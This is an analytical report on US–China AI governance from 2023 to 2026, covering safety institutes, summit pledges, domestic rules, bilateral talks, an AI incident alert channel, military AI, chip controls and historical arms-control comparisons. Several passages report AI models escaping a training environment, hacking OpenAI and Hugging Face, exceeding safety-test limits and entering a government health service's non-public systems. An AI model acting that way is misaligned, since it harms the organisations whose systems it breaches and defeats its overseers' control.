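The United States and Britain announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In May 2024 ten countries and the European Union promised to coordinate this work in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). That November their institutes held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco, and have since run joint tests to learn how to get comparable results.

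The Trump administration kept the American institute but changed its purpose, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that regulation in the name of national security had held innovators back for too long. The centre still tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. It also studies foreign competitors, and that autumn it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable than American ones and much easier to hijack. The finding may well be right, but Chinese officials are unlikely to accept safety results from an agency that is also charged with promoting American AI.

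The international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and now describes its work as measurement and evaluation. The United States remains a member.

China set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, and presented it at the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities, state research institutes and laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a new agency. The association gives foreign institutes a Chinese body to talk to, but it has no known power to require a company to hand over a model, and much of its work has been representing China abroad.

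Some Chinese specialists want to work with their American counterparts on testing, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested exchanges on how to evaluate models and joint exercises for AI accidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would include methods of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, but she warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. When she wrote in May 2026, Western governments had been developing shared testing methods without China for two years.

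### What each government wants from international rules

Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It supports testing AI systems according to their risk and keeping them under human control. It also opposes exclusive groups of countries and the use of technological monopolies to hold others back, which is a complaint about the United States. The initiative calls on governments to respect one another's sovereignty, so nothing in it would interfere with the Communist Party's use of AI for surveillance or censorship.

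In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In October 2026 China followed with a document called the Xiong'an Vision. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes it as a call for UN-centred regulation and more sharing of open-source AI with developing countries.

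China says it wants every country to have a voice in AI governance and a share of AI's benefits. Many governments have reason to like the idea, since a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. The policy also suits China. Its companies release many of their models for anyone to download, so wider adoption brings them users, and in a forum where every state has a vote, China can usually find more support than the United States can.

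The American position changed when Trump succeeded Biden. Biden's government wanted to develop common standards, first with allies. Trump's AI Action Plan, published three days before Li's proposal, listed more than 90 measures for winning what it called a race. The plan criticized international bodies for promoting burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and said Chinese companies had influenced some of them. It called for the United States to export complete packages of chips, models and software to its allies, so that other countries would build on American technology.

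At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements needing careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on preventing security risks and to keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism agreed by the two leaders.

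American officials say they refuse mainly because regulation would slow American companies and let a rival win, and because letting the UN decide the future of AI would violate national sovereignty. Neither reason rules out safety requirements that the United States sets for itself, and in 2026 it began to move toward them.

### What each was building

China's cabinet adopted a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. In August 2025 it added the AI Plus programme, which aims for 70% use of AI devices and agents across key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 also gives AI a central place, and China slowed none of these plans after a summit.

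American investment is much larger and comes mostly from companies. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion in total that year, largely on data centres. Alibaba had promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, and ByteDance reportedly planned to spend 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) in 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. Those were a minority of the world's machines, and Chinese owners have become more secretive, so the true gap may be smaller. American export controls also limit what Chinese companies can buy, so it is hard to interpret China's lower spending as a choice.

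The Chinese and American armed forces are both adopting AI quickly. In its budget for 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, and in July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Early in 2026 it moved to blacklist Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Three years earlier, the US government had been recruiting other countries to join a declaration on responsible military AI.

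The People's Liberation Army has described "intelligentised" warfare as its goal since at least 2019. It does not publish an AI budget, but it publishes many of its purchasing notices. Reuters reported in 2025 that the army had requested DeepSeek's models in a number of these notices, and that researchers connected with the army were studying how to use the models to plan operations and control groups of drones. By then China had endorsed the Hague call to action, which did not forbid these uses.

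### Safety rules at home

China has had binding rules on AI chatbots since before the first summit. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register the service before offering it to the Chinese public. In practice this covers most chatbots. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, the company must have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse.

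These rules delayed companies and cost them money. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the whole public until the end of August, while no American developer faced a comparable legal delay.

Much of the testing is political, however. The first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values," which includes anything that might undermine the state or the party. A model can pass such a test and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon. The measures also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so the company can train a model of any size and use it internally without registering it. A framework that Chinese regulators published in September 2025 covers weapons and the loss of human control over AI, but companies do not have to follow it.

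The US government has alternated between requirements and voluntary arrangements. Two days before the Bletchley summit, Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with his approach. By then, California had passed one of the most demanding state AI laws, which required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents from January 2026.

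The Trump administration became more cautious during 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI's models broke out of a training environment and hacked OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot also went beyond the limits of their safety tests. Trump still rejected calls to slow down, writing that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that his administration had set up a forceful review of models before release, though the administration called it voluntary.

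On 29 September Trump signed an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Reuters, they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, but ignoring them would be risky for a company that sells to the government and needs its permission to export. Complying may cost more than complying with some laws. It is too early to know whether the companies will comply, and the government has not said what happens to one that fails an audit.

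American developers also publish more about what their models can do. They usually release a long report with each major model, including tests of whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In 2025 METR, an independent American evaluator, listed a dozen companies that had published plans for managing severe risks, and none was Chinese. Chinese developers have started to catch up. Seventeen signed safety commitments with an industry association in December 2024, and DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model the following year. Such tests matter more when a company lets anyone download its model, as DeepSeek does, because it cannot withdraw the model if a danger is discovered later.

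### What the forums changed

The international pledges required very little of governments compared with these domestic measures. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argues that the Seoul text on military AI would achieve nothing unless governments paid to carry it out. The same is true of most of the summit declarations, because they did not require any government to close a laboratory, delay a model or show a rival its test results.

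China's registration rules predate the summits and grew out of earlier rules on online content. There is more evidence that the summits influenced American policy. The timing of Biden's order and the announcement of the American safety institute suggests that officials wanted something to present at Bletchley, and China appears to have presented its own association at Paris for the same reason. A summit deadline can make a government finish work it was already considering, though this effect is small compared with that of the spending by either country's companies.

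The order ended when the president who signed it left office, but the institute continued its testing work despite a change of name and an administration hostile to its original purpose. It probably survived because its work was useful to Washington, partly as a source of information about Chinese models. The pre-release reviews of 2026 were more a response to that summer's accidents than to any declaration. Trump's government accepted these reviews at home but voted against a UN panel that could only write reports.

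China's willingness to accept an international rule that would constrain it remains almost untested. It has endorsed the general statements and asked for UN rules that American opposition makes unlikely, as it did with inspections under the BWC. It declined the two military texts, which came closest to committing it to something specific.

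## Direct US–China government talks on AI, 2023–2026

China and the United States have also discussed AI directly, at five leaders' meetings and two meetings of officials. They do not appear to have published a joint text on AI. Each government issues its own account after a meeting, so the best guide to what they agreed is what appears in both accounts.

| Meeting | In both accounts | In one account only |
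|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Officials will hold talks on AI | China: complaints about export controls |
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on AI's risks | US: China's misuse of AI. China: American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | More talks on AI | US: keeping powerful models from non-state groups |
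| New York, 20 September 2026 | A dialogue on AI has begun | US: a proposed alert system |
| Washington, 24 September 2026 | A continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | US: a new name for AI |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | | US: human involvement in military decisions. China: AI in general under human control |

### From Woodside to Lima, 2023–2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. They agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Neither government announced a pledge to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, though press reports had predicted one.

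American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans sent technology specialists, led by Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, though it also included officials from the technology ministries. Washington wanted to discuss technical risks and had said in advance that it would not negotiate over its restrictions on Chinese technology. Beijing treated AI as one part of its relationship with the United States, and those restrictions were its main grievance. The governments never held a second round.

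Biden and Xi held their last meeting of Biden's presidency in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that they had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to aisafetychina, the Geneva talks produced this agreement. The talks may have contributed to it, but neither government has published a record of how it came about.

The United States gave up nothing in Lima, because it had adopted the same policy in 2022, along with Britain and France. China changed its public position more, since it had not made a comparable promise before. But there is no sign that Chinese commanders wanted a machine to decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and Xi has spent years tightening the party's control over the armed forces. Neither country can check whether the other is complying, because the software is part of some of each country's most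 secret military systems.

### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

Formal talks on AI then lapsed until President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI. A week later, the United States had issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed working together on safety standards. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had not discussed controls on chips.

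Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was more enthusiastic, counting talks on "AI protocols" among the three main achievements of the visit. He said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state groups and might start within four to eight weeks. China did not confirm the timetable. In late July its foreign ministry still said only that it was willing to carry out what the presidents had agreed.

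The first session took place on 20 September, four months after the summit, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the two sides held the dialogue under their existing trade consultations. The same round also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment.

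The AI talks were easier to arrange under the trade consultations because Bessent and He already met regularly. But neither man commands soldiers or supervises AI laboratories, and a tariff dispute could now also interrupt the AI talks. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

In New York, Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. China accepted the proposal within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

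*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts the two governments published after the visit, and they match almost word for word. Both governments promised a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said the next exchange would be "by November 2026," while China's State Council said "in November 2026."

The texts also use different names for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said Xi had agreed to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The disagreement is trivial, but it is a reason for some caution about agreements that only American officials report.

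A more detailed document may exist. *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper* (Mark, 2026), a blog post, cites the Japanese news agency Kyodo for Bessent's statement that the two sides had a written framework. This is thin evidence, and neither government appears to have published one.

### Why the talks resumed

Both governments had become worried about AI models' ability to hack. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic reported that hackers connected with China had used AI to carry out much of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Its Mythos model added to the worry in spring 2026. In an essay published during Trump's visit, researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, cited Mythos as an example of how quickly capabilities were advancing. Bessent aimed to keep such models from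 non-state groups, an interest both governments share because criminals could use the models against banks or hospitals in either country.

The best-known accident came in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Trump and Xi had already agreed to a dialogue two months earlier, but the accident may have helped turn that general dialogue into a plan for alerts. No government had ordered the attack, but officials in Beijing might have doubted that if the victim had been a Chinese power company.

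Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua University specialist who had suggested joint exercises for AI accidents, had already warned before the Beijing summit that people could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. She proposed ways for the two countries to communicate about incidents, so the idea did not depend on the Hugging Face hack.

The diplomatic calendar also mattered, because Trump and Xi planned to meet four times in 2026 and needed something to announce at each summit. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, said in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) that an alert system was easily within reach for both countries. This helps explain why the two governments went from a proposal to an agreement in less than a week. It also suggests that they chose the channel partly because it required so little of them. At the September summit,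 Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### The incident channel

In September Bessent described an alert system for incidents that could threaten national security. In a speech on 10 November, he said either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. A week later the governments had still not publicly explained what counted as serious, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

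The channel does not appear to be working yet. Both governments agreed in September to establish it, and in November Bessent said they were setting it up. Neither government has announced its opening, publicly tested it or reported using it.

The reporting threshold will largely decide whether the channel is useful. If the two governments had to report only incidents that affected the other country, the United States would not have had to tell China about the incident at Hugging Face, an American company. A broader rule would require an alert whenever a developer lost control of an advanced model, wherever the damage occurred. That would give the other side more time to prepare, because AI agents can move between networks faster than investigators can trace them. The broader rule would also produce more alerts about minor incidents. In June, for example, an OpenAI model in a training exercise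 entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, though the company found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records.

Governments would also find a broad rule harder to accept, because reporting a serious accident would mean telling their main rival something about what their most advanced models can do and how the safeguards failed. Coe and Vaynman describe the same difficulty with weapons inspections. An alert can reveal much less than an inspection, but a government that controls what it discloses can leave out the most important facts.

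Companies will usually know about an accident before any government, and Harjani regards their absence from the plan as a serious gap. Unless developers have to report incidents promptly to their own governments, officials could have nothing to send through the channel, even if they staff it around the clock.

A government that had used AI to attack its rival could also send an alert falsely claiming that a model had escaped. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries that officials could instead mistake a real accident for an attack, because the two countries share no criteria for judging such an incident. Agreed evidence, such as records of what a model did and when its developer shut it down, would reduce both risks, but the governments have not said whether an alert would include any.

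Earlier direct lines between the two countries have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the line worked, but China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for AI crises, and that it requires the two sides to recognise shared vulnerabilities rather than trust each other. He wants named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures, none of which the governments have published. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also agreed at the September summit to speed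 up work on military crisis communications. This could help if an AI incident involved the armed forces.

### Human involvement in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, and called this one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reprints the Reuters report of the interview.

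Bessent described the agreement in several ways that do not mean the same thing. He first said "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He added that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions." Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

Taken literally, the first version would cover a great deal, because it requires human involvement in every decision. Ships already carry defences that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, and the requirement might rule out that setting when AI controls it. The last version would change very little. A general could order an attack and let software choose every target, because a human would have launched the operation. "Involved" is also weak, since it could describe an officer who approves hundreds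 of recommendations without time to examine them.

China does not appear to have confirmed any of these versions, but it does not seem to have denied Bessent's claim either. In China's official account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), Xi's only remarks on AI are his general call for safety cooperation and human control, which does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither government had explained how the commitment would work.

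Until Beijing publishes a similar sentence on military decisions, the Shenzhen agreement is better described as an American report of what Xi said than as a Chinese commitment. After Lima, both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons. Bessent may well have reported the Shenzhen conversation accurately, since Xi's general statement is compatible with Bessent's account and an official summary of an hour's discussion leaves a lot out.

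The narrow versions would also be easy for both countries to accept. Both are buying autonomous weapons, but neither is known to want software to start a major military operation without human approval. A commitment on who selects targets would constrain their existing programmes more, but Bessent did not report one.

### Whether the November round took place

In September both governments promised another exchange by the end of November. As of 17 November they had not announced a date, and neither appears to have reported a separate meeting of officials since then.

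The two governments may regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. The Korea Times wrote in September that the promise probably referred to the presidents' November meeting, and Bessent said before the summit that it would advance the dialogue. If the summit counts, the governments barely kept their promise, because the presidents had an hour for AI, trade, Taiwan and everything else.

Bessent had set out a more substantial agenda in his speech of 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command of them. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list those subjects, and there is no public evidence that officials have discussed them in any detail.

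### Chips and copied models

The American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has often tightened its controls shortly before or after a meeting between the two governments. It expanded the chip rules in October 2023, four weeks before Woodside. In May 2024, a week before the Geneva talks, it revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to the Chinese company Huawei. It expanded the chip rules again in December 2024, two weeks after Lima.

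On 16 November 2026, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department again moved to restrict China's access to chips. The new steps covered those in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power that they could not legally import. Bessent said afterwards that the government had curtailed this remote access.

The United States loosened one of its chip controls in December 2025, when Trump said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 to China, though not its more advanced Blackwell chips. The AI talks are unlikely to explain the change, because the dialogue was announced five months later and his officials say they have not negotiated over chip controls in the talks.

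China has made little use of the offer. By May 2026 Nvidia had reportedly shipped no H200 chips there, although the Commerce Department had licensed some Chinese buyers. CSIS attributes this to limits that the Communist Party placed on purchases. In November Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders", which he put down to China's effort to develop its own chips. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If so, Beijing is accepting slower AI progress now to depend less on American suppliers later, which is a way of competing and not a form of restraint.

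The other dispute is over distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models, but American companies forbid competitors to distill theirs. Distillation can give a company some of a stronger model's abilities with less computing power than its developer used, so it could partly make up for a shortage of chips.

By May 2026 three large American developers had reported such copying. On 8 September, 12 days before the New York talks, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. China called the accusation "groundless". The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking may not apply, because someone can copy a model's answers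 through an ordinary paid account without breaking into anything.

The accusation did not stop the talks, whereas in 2014 China suspended a working group on cyber issues when American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers. In 2026 the United States accused companies rather than officers, and China had a trade truce to protect. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought the two governments might discuss distillation later, once they had built some trust.

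Some of the people most worried about AI's dangers also support the competition. In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development so that safety work could catch up, but also warned that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger. Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. On this view, the United States should slow down only if it can keep its lead, and China has little reason to help it slow down on those terms.

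### A provisional assessment

Neither government is known to have given up anything it valued in the AI talks. Both already intended to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and they will have to give up little for the incident channel until one of them has an embarrassing accident to report. The closest the United States came to a sacrifice was before the dialogue, in December 2025, when the Trump administration paused plans for sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone networks. It did so partly because officials feared for a broader trade deal. The pause shows that talks with China can restrain American policy, but it applied to punishment for hacking and was made partly to protect trade.

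The two governments have resumed talks after a two-year lapse, but this has not visibly changed how fast either country builds AI. The United States continued to tighten its chip controls, and Chinese companies continued to develop models that compete with American ones. CSIS estimates that the United States leads by months rather than years, and such a narrow lead gives both governments a strong reason to keep racing.

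It is too early to judge whether any of this will last. The first attempt at a dialogue ended after a single round. Neither government has renounced the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, but neither can verify that the other is honoring it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce expires less than a month later. If officials open the channel even after the truce fails, that would be better evidence of commitment than anything either side has announced so far.

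The commitments leave plenty of room for substitutes. Under the Lima sentence, armed forces can use AI for everything short of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Bessent's narrowest description of the Shenzhen agreement, AI could run most of a battle once a human had started it. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips rented them abroad and, if the accusations are right, copied American models. Renting the chips broke no promise to Washington, because China never agreed to the export controls.

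## When engagement restrained a power, and whether AI meets those conditions

Governments that negotiated over biological weapons and hacking sometimes changed what they did, but often did not. The first four rows of the table give the results of the four tests for four of these cases. The other rows describe conditions that might explain the results.

| | US biological weapons, from 1969 | Soviet biological weapons, from 1971 | UN norm on infrastructure, from 2015 | China's pledge on commercial hacking, 2015 |
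|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up something valued? | A little | Not at signing; stockpiles from 1989 | No | Little that its leaders valued |
| Departed from the earlier trend? | Yes, before the treaty | No, the programme grew | No | Yes, mostly before the pledge |
| Outlasted the pressure? | Yes | Only in part | No change to test | In the army, but not among civilian spies |
| Moved to a substitute? | Partly, to biodefence | Yes, to hidden sites and standby factories | The norm left pre-positioning open | Yes, to other agencies and targets |
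| Military value | Low | Disputed | High | Low |
| Visibility of violations | Low | Low until a scientist defected | Damage visible, access often hidden | Partial, through security companies |
| Specific threatened penalty | None | None at signing | None | Criminal charges, then sanctions |
| Precision of the promise | Clear on weapons, loose on research | The same | Loose | Fairly clear, but dependent on motive |
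| Leaders' control over the agencies | Good over the army, poor over the CIA | Poor | Mixed | Poor at first, then tighter in the army |

### Which conditions accompany restraint

The Soviet Union and the United States signed the same treaty, but the United States closed its biological weapons programme while the Soviet Union enlarged its own. The promise was equally precise for both, cheating was about equally easy to hide, and neither faced a specific penalty, so none of these conditions can explain the difference. The low value of the weapons explains less than it seems to, since officers in both countries doubted that they were useful. The two governments differed more clearly in who made the decision. Nixon consulted civilian agencies as well as the military, while the Politburo left most military questions to the ministry that ran the programme.

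China offers another comparison, because it accepted the UN norm and the pledge on commercial hacking within about three months of each other, and only the commercial hacking declined. The United States had charged named officers over that hacking and prepared sanctions, and the hacking mattered more to particular companies and army units than to China's leaders. But most of the decline came before the pledge, so little of it can be due to the pledge.

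The Soviet leadership also responded to a specific threat, setting a timetable for destroying its stockpiles once a chemical weapons treaty looked likely to bring inspectors. In all four cases, signing an agreement made little difference by itself. Governments gave things up when their leaders did not value them much, or when keeping them would have had a particular consequence.

These cases are too few to prove much more than that. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only four columns. Some of the conditions also tend to occur together, since leaders can more easily control an agency whose work matters little to them. And restraint may be more common than the cases suggest, because a government that quietly drops a plan leaves little evidence. The American decision not to launch a cyberattack on Libya's air defences became public only because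 officials talked to a newspaper.

### China's last nuclear tests

China's signature of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 is a harder case, because the treaty banned nuclear tests that the Chinese military wanted to continue. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, describe it as the first time China agreed in a multilateral treaty to cap its weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions. China had joined earlier treaties that kept nuclear weapons off the seabed and out of space, but these did not really limit its arsenal.

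The negotiations ran from January 1994 to August 1996. China set off six nuclear explosions between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its usual rate. The Independent reported at the time that China was taking its last opportunity to show it could build smaller warheads. Gill and Medeiros think China's early bargaining positions, including a demand for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, also helped stall the talks while the tests went on. In June 1996 China said it would stop after one more test, and it soon dropped its main objections to the treaty. The *Statement of the Government of the People’s Republic of China* (1996) announced a successful test on 29 July and a moratorium from the following day.

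China was under unusual pressure by then. Japan had suspended its grants after a test in May 1995, and three Central Asian neighbours had protested about the test site near their borders. After France finished its last series in January 1996, no other country was testing. Developing countries overwhelmingly wanted a ban, and China liked to consider itself their leader.

The Chinese government was divided. Weapons scientists and military officers argued that the country was not technically ready, partly because future American missile defences might stop the few warheads it had. The foreign ministry replied that China's standing as a responsible power was at stake and that economic growth required peaceful surroundings. The leadership sided with the foreign ministry.

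By the first of the four tests, this is better evidence of restraint than anything China did over hacking, because its leaders overruled officials who stood to lose. However, the sacrifice may have been smaller than the scientists claimed. China later said it had mastered miniaturised warheads in the 1970s and 1980s, and a committee of the US Congress accused it of stealing American designs. Arnett observed that improving missiles and other delivery systems, which the treaty did not restrict, had become more important than improving warheads.

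China carried out 45 nuclear tests in 32 years and has announced none since. Officially, it has kept to the moratorium, even though neither it nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which is still not in force. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) celebrates the 30 years of the moratorium as proof of China's restraint and reliability.

The United States disputes that record. In February 2026 Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. Washington had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denied the allegation. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan recorded two very small seismic events that day,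 12 seconds apart. No other government had confirmed the allegation by mid-February, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). If the allegation is true, China continued some testing in secret, but on a far smaller scale. DiNanno spoke of preparations for explosions equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT, whereas one Chinese test in the 1990s reached about 60,000 tons.

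The test ban met most of the conditions in the table, but not the condition of low military value. A network of seismic stations can detect all but the smallest explosions. The promise was simple, the Chinese state owned everything involved, and further testing would bring a penalty from Japan. A government may give up something its generals want if the other conditions are favourable, though one case is weak evidence for a general rule.

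### Adapting or learning

In 1996 the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether China's changing arms control policy reflected adaptation or learning. A government adapts when it changes its tactics under pressure but keeps the same aims. It learns when its aims or its view of the world change, for example if it comes to believe that mutual limits make it safer than a larger arsenal would. A government that has only adapted is likely to change back once the pressure eases.

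Most of the evidence on the test ban points to adaptation. China completed its test series before it stopped testing, and Gill and Medeiros found that its leaders justified the decision by national interest, without adopting a more cooperative view of security. China behaved similarly over nuclear exports in the same years. In 1997 it assured Washington in writing that it would not start new nuclear projects with Iran, and the United States agreed to put into effect a nuclear cooperation agreement that had been on hold since 1985. Soon afterwards, a Chinese official implied that the exports could resume. China appears to have refrained from selling Iran certain complete missile systems, but it kept helping Iran make its own.

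Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, describes a Chinese tradition of arms control that developed while China was much weaker than its rivals. It protects military modernisation, puts building capability ahead of reassuring others, and relies on secrecy. China signed the test ban after a last series of tests, which fits this tradition well.

Some evidence also suggests learning. In 1997 China's foreign ministry created an arms control department, and a growing number of Chinese specialists made careers in the subject. China also kept its moratorium on testing after Japan lifted its sanction by restoring grants in March 1997. But it may have done so because it already had the warheads it needed, or because it feared that others would resume testing if it did. In later work Johnston put more weight on governments' desire for one another's approval, which can change what they do without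 changing their view of security.

Accepting inspectors would be a stronger sign of learning. In *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a member of the Chinese delegation recalls that China held out until late in the talks over the possible abuse of on-site inspections. Thirty years later, Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) that the United States was pressing for the two countries to inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

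### What outsiders can see of AI

AI does not meet the condition that a capability have low value, because both governments treat it as central to their economic and military strength. Whether they could detect each other's violations depends on what a rule limits.

Chips are the easiest part of AI to track. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the only machines that can print them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration would let governments track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building.

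Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the companies. But knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips might remain untraceable after a determined search.

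Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. The table gives sizes in H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power.

| Size of data centre | Power | What a satellite sees |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or large chillers, odd beside so small a building |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
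| 100 H100s | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Those results assume that nobody was hiding the data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers working from public sources.

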